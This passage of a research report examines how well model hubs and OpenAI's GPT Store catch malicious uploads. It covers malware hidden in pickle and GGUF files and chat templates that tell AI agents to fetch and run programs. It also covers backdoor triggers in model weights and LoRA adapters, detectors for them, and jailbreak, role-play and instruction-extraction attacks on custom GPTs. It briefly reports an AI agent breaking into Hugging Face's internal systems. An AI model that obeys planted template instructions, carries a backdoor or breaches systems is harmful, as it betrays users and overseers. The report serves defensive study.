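| February 2025 | 2 models | – | Removed within 24 hours of the report | Not flagged as unsafe | ReversingLabs |
| March 2026 | 1 fake Qwen2 model | 108 | At least 3 days | "No issue" or still in the queue | *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* |
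| May 2026 | 1 LoRA upload | – | Still available when Ali reported it | Unsafe | Ali |
| May 2026 | 1 lookalike, with 6 related uploads | About 244,000, almost certainly inflated | Topped the trending list in under 18 hours; removed after the report | – | HiddenLayer |
| October 2026 | 31 repositories | Over 32,000 | One copy still available at publication | No threat found | Antipov, on Pluto Security |
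| November 2026 | 13 repositories | – | Less than a day | No warning on the second model | ThreatRoundup, on JFrog |

### Attacks that don't depend on a malicious model

Some attackers use Hugging Face simply because it is a well-known site with free storage. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, April 2026) described a malicious JavaScript package whose operator used the hub to deliver malware and, in newer versions, also to store stolen data in private datasets. In December, The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) counted 3,501 Spaces that promoted fake video game cheats, and one of the installers contained a program that steals passwords. People looking for game cheats have no interest in AI models, so even a perfect model scanner would have protected few of them.

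The software that loads a model can also have flaws. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three such flaws in a library that Hugging Face publishes for running image models. Each let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it, even if the user had refused permission for custom code.

Users also have to trust the hub itself. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems in July, the company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

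### Malspark's scan of the whole hub

Nearly all these discoveries began with one suspicious upload, but on 26 November 2026 Malspark, a small security project, searched every public model repository on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the scan covered 3,273,389 repositories and found five malicious models, which together had 2,428 downloads by the following day. Düzgün acknowledges that "victims" is an overstatement, because Hugging Face counts downloads and one person may account for several.

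All five were GGUF files from two accounts, which advertised them as "uncensored", meaning that someone had altered the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The label was good bait because the companies that make the original models don't offer such versions, so people who want one are used to downloading it from a stranger.

Two of the models carried a hidden Windows program that could steal passwords, record keystrokes and give its operator control of the computer. The program did not run by itself. The account uploaded the models with ordinary chat templates, then changed the templates on 26 November so that the models' output would include a request to run a command that started the program. A user who inspected the template on the first day would have found nothing wrong.

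The other three models were identical and targeted people who run AI agents. Their templates added hidden instructions for any agent with command-line access to download and run a program from the internet. Malspark could not recover that program, so nobody but the attackers knows what it would have done.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that antivirus engines and pickle scanners did not flag the poisoned files while they were online. Researchers had known of the underlying weakness since July 2025, when the security company Pillar Security showed that a chat template can hide instructions.

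Hugging Face disabled all five models soon after Malspark published, as Faisal (2026) reported on 28 November in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. Downloads had risen to 2,807 by then. The accounts had uploaded the models between 21 and 24 November, so each was available for a week at most. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found an exact copy of one file on Ollama, another site for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads on 29 November. Disabling the models on Hugging Face did not affect that copy or any already on people's computers.

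The scan that found five malicious models out of 3.27 million was narrower than that total suggests. Malspark's tool examines chat templates and looks for data hidden in GGUF files. According to ThreatRoundup, the scan read 572,184 templates. Faisal puts the number of repositories with GGUF files at 226,310, so most of the 3.27 million had no GGUF file in which a program could be hidden. The tool doesn't assess the code in pickle files, or Python scripts like those in the campaign that Pluto found, so the scan doesn't show how common those attacks are.

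The scan's date also affected the result. All five models were at most five days old when it ran, so the same search a week earlier would have found none of them. It ran two days too late to find the 13 repositories that JFrog had reported. Attacks through GGUF files may have only just begun, or earlier ones may have appeared and disappeared unnoticed. Unlike a single scan, repeated scans could show which happened.

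Within those limits, the scan is good evidence that few other public GGUF models on Hugging Face contained the same tricks that day. It could have missed a program hidden in a way its rules don't cover, and it wasn't designed to find harmful behaviour trained into the weights. The scan also shows that a small project can check the whole hub for a known trick. Hugging Face and its scanning partners have far more resources, so it is hard to see why they hadn't already done so.

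### Scanners that learn what malware looks like

Academic researchers have tried to replace the forbidden list with something less brittle. SafePickle, the scanner that Ohayon and colleagues built, works in three steps:

1. It reads the pickle's instructions without running them.
2. It counts how often each kind of instruction appears and converts the counts into proportions, so that it can compare large and small files.
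3. It passes those proportions to a statistical model, which has learned from earlier files how harmless and malicious pickles differ, and which labels the new file as one or the other.

The researchers also tested versions that learn without labelled examples. None of them depends on recognising a particular function, so a malicious file can't evade them just by using a function that nobody had listed.

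To train and test SafePickle, they collected 727 files from Hugging Face and labelled 648 as harmless and 79 as malicious. They scored each scanner by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged files that really are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that the scanner flags. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

SafePickle scored 90.01% on a measure that is high only when a scanner catches most malicious files and raises few false alarms. Four existing tools (Modelscan, Fickling, ClamAV and VirusTotal) scored between 7.23% and 62.75% on the same files. Flagging every file would have scored about 20%, so the lowest-scoring tool must have missed most of the malicious files.

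The F1 score doesn't show how many false alarms a scanner raises. If SafePickle's precision and recall were equal, a score of 90% would mean that it caught 71 of the 79 malicious files and wrongly flagged about eight of the 648 harmless ones, or a little over 1%. At that rate, scanning the more than 1.5 million pickle-based models on Hugging Face would produce thousands of false alarms.

The researchers also tried SafePickle on files that another team had collected for a rival system, PickleBall. PickleBall analyses the source code of each software library to work out what that library's model files need to do, then enforces those limits when the user loads a file, rather than labelling the file. This is less blunt than one list for everybody, but Ohayon and colleagues object that it is hard to apply widely because it needs a complicated set-up and models already verified as harmless. On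 PickleBall's files, SafePickle scored 81.22% and PickleBall 76.09%.

SafePickle's lead there was modest, and its score had dropped by almost nine points, to 81%, on files from a different collection. The lower score is probably the better guide to its performance in use, because new uploads to a hub will keep differing from the training files, especially if uploaders are trying to avoid detection. However, SafePickle was the only tool in the comparison to correctly identify all nine files in a set that other researchers had built to get past scanners. The set is small, but its files were of the kind that defeated Picklescan in 2025.

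Dynamic analysis avoids the problem of interpreting a file correctly by running it, and Ali found the malicious LoRA upload this way. But some malware behaves differently when it is being observed. The password stealer in HiddenLayer's case and the hidden program in Malspark's both checked for signs of an isolated test machine.

Better pickle scanners would solve only part of the problem, because attackers have begun to use other methods. The fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 and the LoRA upload in May both depended on pickle. But the Privacy Filter copycat relied on a separate program that users started themselves, and Pluto's campaign used Python code bundled with the models. The five models Malspark found were GGUF files. JFrog's AI agent put pickle files in its first model but not in its second, the one that drew no warning.

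## Can a hub detect harmful behaviour trained into weights or adapters?

A hub can detect simple backdoors in small language models, but the detectors researchers have tested so far miss several other kinds. All the malware in the previous section was in code, a chat template or a separate program, so a scanner could check a specific place. A backdoor in the weights is spread through the same numbers the model uses for its ordinary tasks.

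A model can have a backdoor without containing any malicious code that a malware scanner could find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can train the model to behave differently when a prompt contains a certain phrase, called a trigger. For example, in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) trained a small programming model that wrote normal code until the trigger appeared in a prompt. It then wrote code that sent its web requests to a different address, which could leak customers' data in a real product.

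In ordinary source code, a rule like this takes a line or two, and a programmer can read the condition. A trained model has no such line, because training slightly changes a huge number of weights, and each weight affects many of the model's answers. Even Bulut's model, which is tiny by current standards, has about 270 million weights.

Trying phrases until one triggers the backdoor is also infeasible. The model's vocabulary has 262,144 tokens (words and pieces of words), so there are about 18 quadrillion possible three-token phrases. Testing all of them at a thousand per second would take more than 500,000 years.

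Many backdoors also respond to phrases that only resemble the trigger, which helps defenders. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's post, reports that in one small model a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

However, strange behaviour doesn't prove that somebody planted it. TrojAI, a research programme run by the US intelligence agencies, found that models often develop similar weaknesses by themselves. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of an image model that learns to associate cows with grass. An attacker could exploit a shortcut like that, and a detector may mistake it for a backdoor.

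### The undetectability theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that nobody can detect certain backdoors in a reasonable amount of time. In its hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on all the bank's tests, but the firm keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application with a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

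The honest model h and the backdoored model h̃ each answer +1 or −1. The key lets the firm turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

The researchers proved this for two kinds of inspector:

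- **An inspector who can only ask the model questions.** The firm can put a backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), and the inspector won't be able to find even one input on which it differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. These are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, and much of internet security already depends on them.
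- **An inspector who has the weights and the training data.** Here the proof covers two fairly simple training methods, Random Fourier Features and a network with one hidden layer. The firm trains on the agreed data in the agreed way and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, which involve finding hidden structure in what looks like random data, are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

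A hub has the model file, so the result about querying a model doesn't limit what it can find. The result about full access does apply to a hub, but only for those two training methods. It doesn't cover the way people train the language and image models they share on hubs, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave other popular methods as an open question. But if its assumptions hold, the theorem does rule out a scanner that can clear every possible model.

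It also says little about ordinary attackers, who usually plant a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves thought that this approach would probably fail to be undetectable. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, goes further, with an argument that runs as follows:

1. An attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, and trains a model on examples labelled according to that rule.
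2. If the backdoor works, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples.
3. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore too hard for the attacker to install in this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and found that the defender could reconstruct the rule whenever the attack worked.

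This is reassuring in theory, but a hub can't use it to scan new uploads, because the defender needs labelled examples of triggers and the hub has none. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover attackers who write a rule directly into the weights, and it is about reconstructing the rule rather than detecting a backdoor.

### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built comes closest to what a hub needs, because it requires only the model's own files. It doesn't need a clean copy of the model or any knowledge of the trigger. It exploits the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. It works in four steps:

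1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs using different settings. Backdoored models often repeat parts of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for fragments of text that keep recurring in those outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of some ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. The model may process the fragment almost separately from the question, its answers may become more predictable, and they may differ from its usual answers.
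4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models (88%) in which the trigger produced a fixed phrase, and five of the six that had learned to write insecure code.

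The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one in four chance of flagging none of the 13.

Most of these tests used the easiest kind of backdoor, a fixed phrase that produces a fixed response. A trigger can also be a topic or a situation, such as the year being 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internal activity. Their methods succeeded on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew what the backdoor did.

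Other methods may give a reviewer a clue without proving anything. *The Trigger in the Haystack* and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined the same backdoored version of Llama 2, which another researcher had published for study. Microsoft's scanner, in the first paper, recovered a working trigger. The second paper's method ranked phrases related to the trigger highest, but none of them set off the backdoor.

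### What TrojAI found

TrojAI started in 2020 and ran a series of competitions in which research teams submitted backdoor detectors. Its organisers tested them on models the teams had never seen. According to Reese and colleagues, two main approaches emerged. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the weights without running the model. It is fast but becomes less effective as models get larger. Trigger inversion works backward to find an input that sets off the backdoor, or the output the attacker wanted. It did better on larger models but needs much more computing power.

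In the language model round of April 2024, detectors from four teams scored perfectly, rating every backdoored model as more suspicious than every clean one. One of them was BAIT, from a team led by Purdue University. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the attacker's chosen output, then checks whether the model continues from there with unusual confidence.

The perfect scores depended partly on the organisers leaving out models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. When they later ran the four winning detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. A weak backdoor could still be useful to an attacker if thousands of people use the model. In an earlier round on question answering, though, most detectors did almost as well on weaker backdoors.

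BAIT also did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models. It caught 92% of the backdoored models in one family, 77% in another and 43% in a third. BAIT competes with their own scanner, so their figures may understate its performance, but TrojAI's organisers had noticed a similar problem. Many detectors were very sensitive to the details of a model's training, and teams had to tune them for each round. A hub can't do this because it doesn't know how strangers trained their uploads.

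TrojAI's report lists language models with more than 7 billion weights among the areas that still need work. It also describes completely removing a backdoor as an unsolved problem, so a hub that finds a backdoor would do better to take the model down than to try to repair it.

### Detectors for LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter should be easier to check than a full model because it contains only the changes to a base model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that checks an adapter without running it. The detector relies on the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule, which tends to concentrate the adapter's changes in one direction. It takes 20 measurements of the size and shape of those changes, and a statistical model turns them into a score.

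In tests on adapters for three families of language models with 2 to 3 billion weights, the method correctly classified all 50 clean adapters and all 50 backdoored ones in each family. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation of clean and backdoored adapters for a model with 1.5 billion weights, using simple measurements of the size of the adapters' changes.

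These scores probably overstate how well such detectors would do on a hub. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained their detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each family. The backdoored adapters in the test used the same two kinds of trigger as the training set. Nearly all the work used adapters of one size that changed the same layer of the model, while adapters on a hub vary far more. The researchers also assumed that the attacker would not try to avoid the detector.

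Bulut got a very different result with a method that compares a model with a trusted original and writes a one-page summary of the words that the changes affect most. A language model reads the summary, along with a description of what the changes were meant to do, and looks for anything suspicious. This caught 40 of 47 backdoors in complete models and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%), but it caught none of 48 in LoRA adapters. When the language model was instead given the differences between the original and altered models on six sample tasks, it caught 41 of the 48.

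The two studies may be compatible, because they looked for different traces. Bulut's method works only if the attacker's words show up in the weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that those words were rarely visible in adapters trained on data that was only 1% poisoned, although their statistical detector still caught the backdoors. They had given it 100 backdoored adapters beforehand, while Bulut's method used none.

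Neither study helps much with Civitai, where most adapters are for image models.

| Detector | Size of models tested | Backdoors caught | Clean models or adapters flagged | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 270 million to 14 billion weights | 36 of 41 with a fixed output; 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | 0 of 13 | The model's files and 510 outputs from it |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, LoRA adapters | 2 to 3 billion | 150 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 500 labelled adapters for each model family |
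| Bulut, complete models | 270 million | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | A trusted original, clean altered versions to compare with, and a description of the intended change |
| Bulut, LoRA adapters, from the weights | 270 million | 0 of 48 | – | The same |
| Bulut, LoRA adapters, from sample outputs | 270 million | 41 of 48 | – | A trusted original, sample tasks and a description of the intended change |

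### Could a hub afford to scan everything?

If Microsoft's scanner took an hour per model on a graphics card that rents for $2 an hour, scanning all of Hugging Face's roughly 3 million models once would cost about $6 million. This estimate is rough because the largest models need several cards, while the scanner doesn't apply to many others, such as image generators. Hugging Face could probably afford this, since Nvidia has agreed to buy it, and it could start with the most downloaded language models.

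BAIT would be much more expensive. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, it did not finish within 24 hours, even on models with only 270 million weights. Scanning every model on the hub for 24 hours at the same hourly price would cost $144 million, and many of the scans would still be incomplete.

Checking a LoRA adapter from its weights takes only a few calculations. Most of the work is in preparing 500 labelled adapters for each family of base models, which would be practical for the most popular families but not for every obscure one.

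Bulut's method relies on an honest description of what the changes should do, but on a public hub that description comes from the uploader, who may be the attacker.

False alarms would probably be a bigger obstacle than computing costs. If a detector wrongly flagged 2.2% of 3 million models, reviewers would have about 66,000 clean models to investigate. Microsoft's scanner would help them more than a detector that gives only a score, because it produces a suspected trigger that they can type in to test the model. A hub could therefore reasonably use Microsoft's approach to choose models for closer review, but there is too little evidence so far to justify blocking uploads automatically.

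### Chat templates are easier to check

Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that an altered chat template can change how a model behaves even when its weights are clean. A hub has a much better chance of catching this than of catching harmful behaviour trained into weights, because a template is readable text.

There are also few templates to read. In April 2026, Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, but the researchers counted only 3,130 distinct templates. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each could read them all in about 13 working weeks. Automatically comparing each template with the original developer's version would be faster, but would also flag legitimate changes, such as added safety instructions.

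Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the researchers' test upload. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models at home, but neither company had committed to a fix by the time the researchers published. By November, attackers were using altered templates to spread malware on the hub.

### Has anyone found a backdoored model in the wild?

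None of these studies reports finding a backdoor that an attacker had trained into a model on a public hub. The public examples they mention come from researchers. Two of the models in Microsoft's tests came from Hugging Face, where another researcher had published them for study. Reese and colleagues cite PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration in which Mithril Security uploaded an altered model to Hugging Face to show that it could spread false news.

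This lack of cases would mean more if people had searched thoroughly with reliable tools. Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned 60 models, most of which they had backdoored themselves. Bulut describes an audit in which two advanced language models examined 103 ordinary public models for backdoors. One flagged two of them, and the other flagged one and gave no verdict on the remaining 102.

Victims may not notice a backdoor either. If a programming model occasionally wrote insecure code for one company, the company's developers would probably put this down to the mistakes that all such models make. A password stealer leaves more evidence, including a program that researchers can analyse and a server that receives the stolen data.

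A better reason to think these backdoors are rare is that attackers have easier options. Someone who wants passwords can steal them with ordinary malware, as the cases on Hugging Face show, without training a model and waiting for a target to type the trigger phrase. This could change as more people let downloaded models write code and operate other software, because attackers could then gain much more from a backdoor.

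## How well did OpenAI's review of plugins and custom GPTs work?

In 2024, at least 2,051 custom GPTs in OpenAI's store openly broke its rules despite the company's review. They made up about 0.3% of the custom GPTs that researchers could find. The published studies can't show what share of harmful submissions the review stopped, because they cover only the GPTs that got through.

Reviewing custom GPTs should be easier for OpenAI than reviewing uploads is for a model hub, because custom GPTs never leave OpenAI's servers. OpenAI can read each one's instructions and switch it off for all users at once.

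### ChatGPT plugins, 2023 to 2024

When OpenAI approved a plugin, it approved a connection to code on the developer's own computers, and users often gave that code access to their accounts on other services, such as Google Drive or GitHub. A plugin could therefore work exactly as described and still put those accounts at risk.

In March 2024 Salt Security (2024), a company that protects connections between online services, reported three types of weakness:

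- **Installation.** A flaw in ChatGPT itself could have let an attacker install a malicious plugin on a victim's account and read messages that ChatGPT passed to it.
- **Identity checks.** PluginLab, a toolkit for building plugins, did not properly check who a user was. An attacker could have taken over accounts on plugins built with it, and one of those plugins led to users' private code on GitHub.
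- **Login links.** Several plugins handled logins carelessly, so an attacker could have taken over the account of anyone who clicked a malicious link.

Honest developers had built the plugins with weak identity checks and login links. A reviewer who looked for bad intentions or tried the plugins out would have found no reason to reject them. Finding the flaws required a security test of the login process.

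According to SecurityWeek, Salt found the flaws in the summer of 2023 and the companies released fixes over the following months. Salt knew of no attacker who had used the flaws.

OpenAI was already retiring plugins when Salt published. Vulners reported that from 19 March 2024, users could no longer install new plugins or start conversations with the ones they had. Custom GPTs, which OpenAI had introduced in November 2023, replaced plugins. Salt warned that custom GPTs' connections to outside services, now called actions, carried similar risks.

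### GPTracker's search of the GPT Store

When the GPT Store opened in January 2024, users had already made more than three million custom GPTs. OpenAI relied on automated checks, human reviewers and user reports to keep out GPTs that broke its rules. *GPTRACKER*, by Shen, Shen and colleagues, provides the best evidence of how well this worked. It describes a system that tracked the store for eight months.

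The store's front page showed only about 200 GPTs, so the researchers had to find the rest by searching. Their system worked as follows:

1. Every two weeks from 26 March 2024, it searched the store for each of the 10,000 most common English words and saved the public details of every GPT that came up. After 16 rounds it had 755,297.
2. A language model read each GPT's name, description and conversation starters (the sample questions that its builder displays). It scored the GPT for each kind of forbidden use.
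3. Two researchers checked the 3,166 GPTs that scored above a threshold. They counted a GPT as misused only if both agreed.

This left 2,051 misused GPTs from 1,634 builders. The researchers looked for eleven forbidden scenarios and found examples of all except child sexual abuse material.

The researchers then tested whether the GPTs did what they advertised. Of the 2,051 GPTs, 1,314 had conversation starters, which the researchers used to open 4,579 conversations. These produced 28,464 "flows", or single messages between the user, the model and any tools. Testing the whole store this way would have taken four to six years, because OpenAI limited each account to 40 prompts every three hours.

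The table gives the number of misused GPTs in each scenario and how often they answered when they used no tools. Some GPTs appear in more than one row.

| Forbidden scenario | Misused GPTs | Test questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 710 | 77% |
| Fraud | 544 | 59% |
| Economic harm, such as gambling | 338 | 77% |
| Pornography | 174 | 78% |
| Physical harm | 156 | 73% |
| Malware | 148 | 84% |
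| Hate speech | 123 | 46% |
| Privacy violation | 50 | 58% |
| Political lobbying | 26 | 82% |
| Government decisions | 8 | 94% |

ChatGPT's safeguards evidently stopped some of these GPTs from working, especially those meant for hate speech, but the GPTs still answered most of the questions. Not every answer was dangerous, since some builders' sample questions were mild. The most popular misused GPT, with about 300,000 interactions, rewrote machine-written text so that AI detectors would not recognise it. It ranked 18th in the store's writing category, so a reviewer who checked only the top of each list would have come across it.

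GPTs that called outside services answered every question in the illegal activity and pornography scenarios. However, only 22 of the GPTs tested called such services, in 49 conversations, so these rates are much less reliable than the ones in the table.

One GPT explained how to cross a border illegally, which the ordinary GPT-4o model refused to do. The researchers extracted the GPT's instructions and found a widely known jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules. Outsiders have to extract a GPT's instructions, but OpenAI already has them all and could search them for known jailbreaks.

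Shen and colleagues checked the web addresses attached to all the GPTs and found 50 that at least four security companies considered malicious. These addresses appeared on 446 GPTs, most of which posed as legitimate services. One builder made 80 GPTs, including a supposed coding assistant and a logo designer, that displayed a link to a suspected malware site. Users had interacted with GPTs linked to that site 139,435 times, though the study doesn't show how many clicked the link.

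The figure of 2,051 is therefore a minimum. It leaves out GPTs with innocent descriptions, and the language model's filter also missed some whose descriptions revealed their purpose. When the researchers tried the filter on 459 GPTs they had labelled by hand, it caught 83% of the misused ones. That sample included about as many high-scoring GPTs as low-scoring ones, but low scorers were probably far more common in the store, so the filter may have missed a larger share there.

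### What happened after researchers reported GPTs

On 11 September 2024, Shen and colleagues gave OpenAI a list of 1,804 misused GPTs. Two weeks later, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone, the largest removal of misused GPTs in the study's data. Many had been in the store for months. OpenAI was evidently willing to remove them once it had a list, so its main difficulty seems to have been finding them, even though the researchers had done so using only public text and a cheap language model.

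Only five of 1,634 builders were found to have made new versions of GPTs that OpenAI had removed. One replacement appeared about three days later, without the word in the title that had revealed its purpose. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could only match GPTs published from the same account, and anyone who came back under a new account would have looked like a new builder.

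### The study that found 58.7%

In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested whether custom GPTs follow OpenAI's rules. They searched the store for words associated with three areas the rules restrict: romantic companionship, cybersecurity and academic work. To test the relevant rule, they had a language model write five direct questions for each GPT, such as how to build a tool that monitors someone's online activity without their consent. GPT-4o judged the answers, and a GPT failed if even one answer broke the rule.

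Of the 782 GPTs tested, 459 (58.7%) failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones.

The automatic judge matched one researcher's labels on 39 of 40 answers, giving it an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.975. With so few answers, its true error rate could be several times higher than 1 in 40. The researchers had also planned to use deceptive questions, such as requests framed as fiction, but dropped them because labellers could hardly agree on which answers broke the rules.

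Rodriguez and colleagues then put the same questions to ordinary ChatGPT. They managed to repeat 688 of the 782 sets of questions, and GPT-4 got the same overall result as the custom GPT in 93% of them. In 34 sets the custom GPT failed and GPT-4 passed, and in 14 the reverse happened. The researchers concluded that most violations come from the base model, the general model that every custom GPT runs on.

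One heavily used GPT was presented only as a tool for searching and summarising documents, but it wrote a complete university essay when asked. Even if OpenAI had rejected that GPT, its users would have got the same essay from ChatGPT.

### Why the two figures differ

| | Shen and colleagues | Rodriguez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPTs examined | 755,297, found with 10,000 common English words | 782, found with words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework" |
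| What counted against a GPT | A purpose that fits one of ten forbidden scenarios | One or more answers that broke the rule for its area |
| Evidence | Name, description and conversation starters | Answers to five test questions |
| Who decided | A language model, then two people who had to agree | A language model |
| Result | 2,051 (0.27%) | 459 (58.7%) |

Much of the difference comes from sampling. Searching the store for "girlfriend" mostly turns up companion GPTs, so their failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate across the whole store. If all 459 failing GPTs had been in the larger collection, they would have made up only 0.06% of it.

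The studies also used different definitions of harm. Shen and colleagues had no category for romantic companionship or for academic dishonesty in general, although their fraud category included tools for disguising machine-written text. The two definitions overlap most in cybersecurity, where only 7.4% of the GPTs failed.

The biggest difference is whether a custom GPT is judged by its purpose or by its answers. A homework helper has a respectable purpose, but it fails the behavioural test if it writes one essay that a student could hand in. Counting only the cases where the custom GPT failed and GPT-4 passed lowers the failure rate from 58.7% to 4.9% (34 of 688). Most of the remaining difference probably reflects the choice of search words.

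The 0.3% figure is the better measure of the review, because a reviewer can reject a GPT with a forbidden purpose but can't change how the underlying model answers questions. The 58.7% figure mainly reflects ChatGPT's own behaviour in three sensitive areas.

Romantic GPTs are a partial exception. OpenAI's rule prohibited GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", so a virtual girlfriend's purpose alone violated it, even if ChatGPT would have flirted in the same way when asked. Nearly all the romantic GPTs failed, which reflects badly on the review because a search for one obvious word was enough to find them. The exact rate is less certain because the researchers also searched for "relationship", which could bring up GPTs that give advice to couples, and their judge treated sustained affectionate language as a violation.

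The 0.3% figure is the share of GPTs in the store that were openly harmful after OpenAI's checks, so even it doesn't show how many harmful GPTs the review caught. If builders had submitted 20,000 openly harmful GPTs, the 2,051 that remained would mean that OpenAI had stopped about 90% of them, but if they had submitted 2,500, it would have stopped only 18%. Shen and colleagues recommend that OpenAI publish regular safety reports on the store. If those reports included the number of rejected submissions, outsiders could work out which estimate is closer.

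The two teams also had very different experiences when they reported their findings. Rodriguez and colleagues emailed OpenAI evidence of the violations. Five days later, OpenAI replied and directed them to a public form, which they would have had to fill in separately for each GPT. Two weeks after that, seven of the GPTs were gone. OpenAI may have seen little point in removing GPTs that answered much as ChatGPT did, or the report may never have reached anyone who could act on it.

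Cost does not justify skipping tests of behaviour. Writing the questions and judging the answers for all 782 GPTs cost $10.06, so doing the same for three million would cost about $39,000, plus the cost of running the GPTs. Paying people to spend five minutes on each would cost nearly $4 million at the wage the researchers assumed. But a test that fails more than half the GPTs in some areas would overwhelm reviewers. Shen and colleagues suggest the more useful approach of looking for GPTs that behave worse than the original model. In the smaller study, this would have left reviewers with 34 GPTs to examine instead of hundreds.

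### GPTs that a hostile user can misuse

A dishonest user can also misuse a custom GPT that was built honestly. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, tested 14,904 GPTs with prompts designed to make them misbehave. They drew the GPTs at random from a collection of about 349,000, so their results are more representative of the store than those of a keyword search.

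More than 95% of the GPTs tested lacked adequate protection. Role-play prompts worked on 96.5% of them, about 92% revealed their builder's instructions, and 91.2% produced phishing content. Nearly a third failed all seven types of test. The most popular GPTs were not reliably safer.

Ogundoyin and colleagues assumed that the attacker is the user, so these figures don't mean that reviewers overlooked 14,000 malicious GPTs. A user might talk a recipe assistant into writing a phishing email even though it wasn't built for crime. OpenAI's base models also failed some of the tests, although the researchers found them generally more secure than the custom GPTs. A reviewer could send a GPT back for leaking its instructions, but stronger safeguards in the base model would protect millions of GPTs at once.

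### Personal data sent to other companies

Few custom GPTs connect to outside services, but those that do can send users' data beyond OpenAI's control. Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, collected the public details of 343,122 GPTs and found 8,192 with at least one action, which is a connection to an outside service. They could analyse 5,286 of these, which had 44,102 parameters in total, each a slot for one piece of information that the GPT sends out, such as a city or an email address.

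About 35% of the parameters could carry personal or sensitive data. The most common kind, with 5,083 parameters, could carry a user's whole message or conversation. Another 779 were for passwords, which OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* now forbid developers to collect.

Some builders wrongly expected ChatGPT to protect their users. One builder set up an action to receive the user's original request with any names blanked out. When the researchers set up their own copy of the service, ChatGPT sent it the full text, including names.

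OpenAI required every GPT with an action to link to a privacy policy. Only 792 GPTs (15%) had a policy that covered everything they sent, and that figure overstates compliance because 753 of them sent no personal data and had nothing to disclose. Only the other 39 sent personal data and fully disclosed it. For another 2,004 GPTs, the policy was missing, was unreachable or covered none of the relevant data.

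These numbers are approximate because Carrillo and colleagues classified the parameters and policies with software that made some mistakes. But some failures were obvious. Hundreds of the policy links led to Google's website and 142 to the Canadian government's, where users couldn't find out what an unrelated hobbyist's GPT did with their data. This is stronger evidence against the review than the jailbreak results, because a reviewer could have spotted the problem by opening the link.

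### How OpenAI reviews apps in 2026

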